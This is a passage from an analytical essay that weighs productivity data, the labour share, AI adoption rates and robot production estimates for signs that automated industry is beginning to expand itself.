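Fortune (2026) reports an estimate by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson that US productivity rose by about 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% a year over the previous decade. The US government had cut its count of new jobs for 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000 while output kept growing at a healthy pace, so output per worker was higher than the earlier count had implied. Brynjolfsson took this as a sign that earlier investments in AI were starting to pay off.

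The extra 1.3 percentage points would be worth around $390 billion in a $30 trillion economy, which is a lot to attribute to AI. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate rose by less than $24 billion during 2025. If AI caused the whole improvement, each extra dollar of their sales corresponded to about $17 of extra output, even if all their customers were American. Counting other companies' AI sales and free use would lower that ratio, but ordinary year-to-year variation is an easier explanation for at least part of the increase.

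Brynjolfsson also directs the Stanford lab, whose July update reported no break in the growth of output per hour. The two results are compatible because one good year doesn't establish a new trend.

The spread of AI at work gives some reason to expect more. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an article from *The Economist*, cites an estimate that 41% of American workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, up from 31% a year earlier. Only about 13% of working-age adults used it every day. Many workers who already use AI could use it much more even if the models didn't improve further.

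The labour share of national income has been falling, but as of July 2026 the decline seemed to be following its old trend. A handover between the loops would eventually require a much steeper decline. Even that might not be evidence of a handover, because higher profits reduce the labour share whether they come from automation or from a lack of competition.

The Stanford researchers also publish a figure that is closer to the labour-cost marker. It is the share of each dollar spent on electronics that goes to owners of capital instead of workers, counted across the whole supply chain. If the share were 100%, machines could make more machines without any paid human work. In July 2026 it was flat or falling slightly. The highest share for any industry was also flat, and below its peak from earlier in the century.

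This is the best available evidence on how far chip making has moved toward automation, and it shows no movement. But it covers electronics in general and relies mostly on American data, while TSMC makes most AI chips in Taiwan. It is also an average over everything the industry sells, so it could miss a change in what the next data centre costs.

### Robots, factories and the people who build them

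Physical automation will probably be the slowest part of the handover, and robots are better documented than chip factories or construction. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates how many robots the world made in 2025 and how fast production had grown since 2022.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Time for yearly production to double |
|---|---|---|
| Human-shaped | 16,000 | 6 months |
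| Four-legged | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

The number of human-shaped robots appears to be growing very fast, but most of them don't do useful work. Wang, summarising a 2026 report by the research firm Interact Analysis, puts the 2025 total somewhat higher, at more than 20,000, and says only about 10% went into real-world use. Customers bought the rest mainly for research, data collection and entertainment. On these figures, roughly 2,000 new robots started real jobs that year, many of them in small trials.

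Rapid growth in robot production is not by itself a sign that the economy-wide loop has taken over. Human-run factories were already doubling their output of humanoid robots twice as fast as Davidson and Hadshar expected a self-replicating stock of robots to double, because output had started from almost nothing. Human-run factories have also expanded large industries quickly when somebody paid for it. American fighter plane production grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it.

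Denain and Rivière ask how far ordinary, human-run industry could go if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. With unlimited money, new factories would take six to nine months to build in China, and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts would be precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. If robot makers bought the world's entire current supply of these gears, they could build about 500,000 humanoid robots a year.

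By one estimate, the world could clearly reach production of 1.5 to 3 million robots a year by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. Even at 10 million, if each robot worked four times as many hours as a person, a year's production would add the equivalent of 40 million workers, or about 1% of the world's workforce of 3.6 billion. A sudden improvement in robot software would therefore take years to greatly change the world's physical output.

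The compute supply chain might change sooner, because it employs far fewer people than the world economy does. For comparison, Denain and Rivière estimate that 40,000 builders and another 40,000 to 120,000 factory staff could build and run enough plants to make 10 million humanoid robots a year, not counting the workers who supply the parts and materials. A few months of production at the 2030 rate would easily provide enough robots to replace those builders and factory staff, if the robots could do their jobs.

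Denain and Rivière mostly leave out robots that help build more robots, so their figures are a useful baseline for what people could achieve without that help. If production far exceeded those figures while the number of human builders and factory workers stayed level or fell, that would be evidence that automated industry had begun to expand itself. Their estimates also assume that people build the factories, and the Stanford update has no separate indicator for construction. Every new chip factory and data centre depends on construction, but progress in automating it could be easy to miss.

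Official statistics directly cover only one of the four markers, growth, which showed no sustained acceleration by mid-2026. The Stanford figure for electronics is a rough substitute for labour's share of the cost of compute. The threshold is calculated from uncertain estimates of automation and research. No comparable statistic exists for demand from AI-run production. Cloud companies know who rents their chips, but to measure that demand they would also need to know how much of each customer's income comes from work that AI did, and few customers could tell them.
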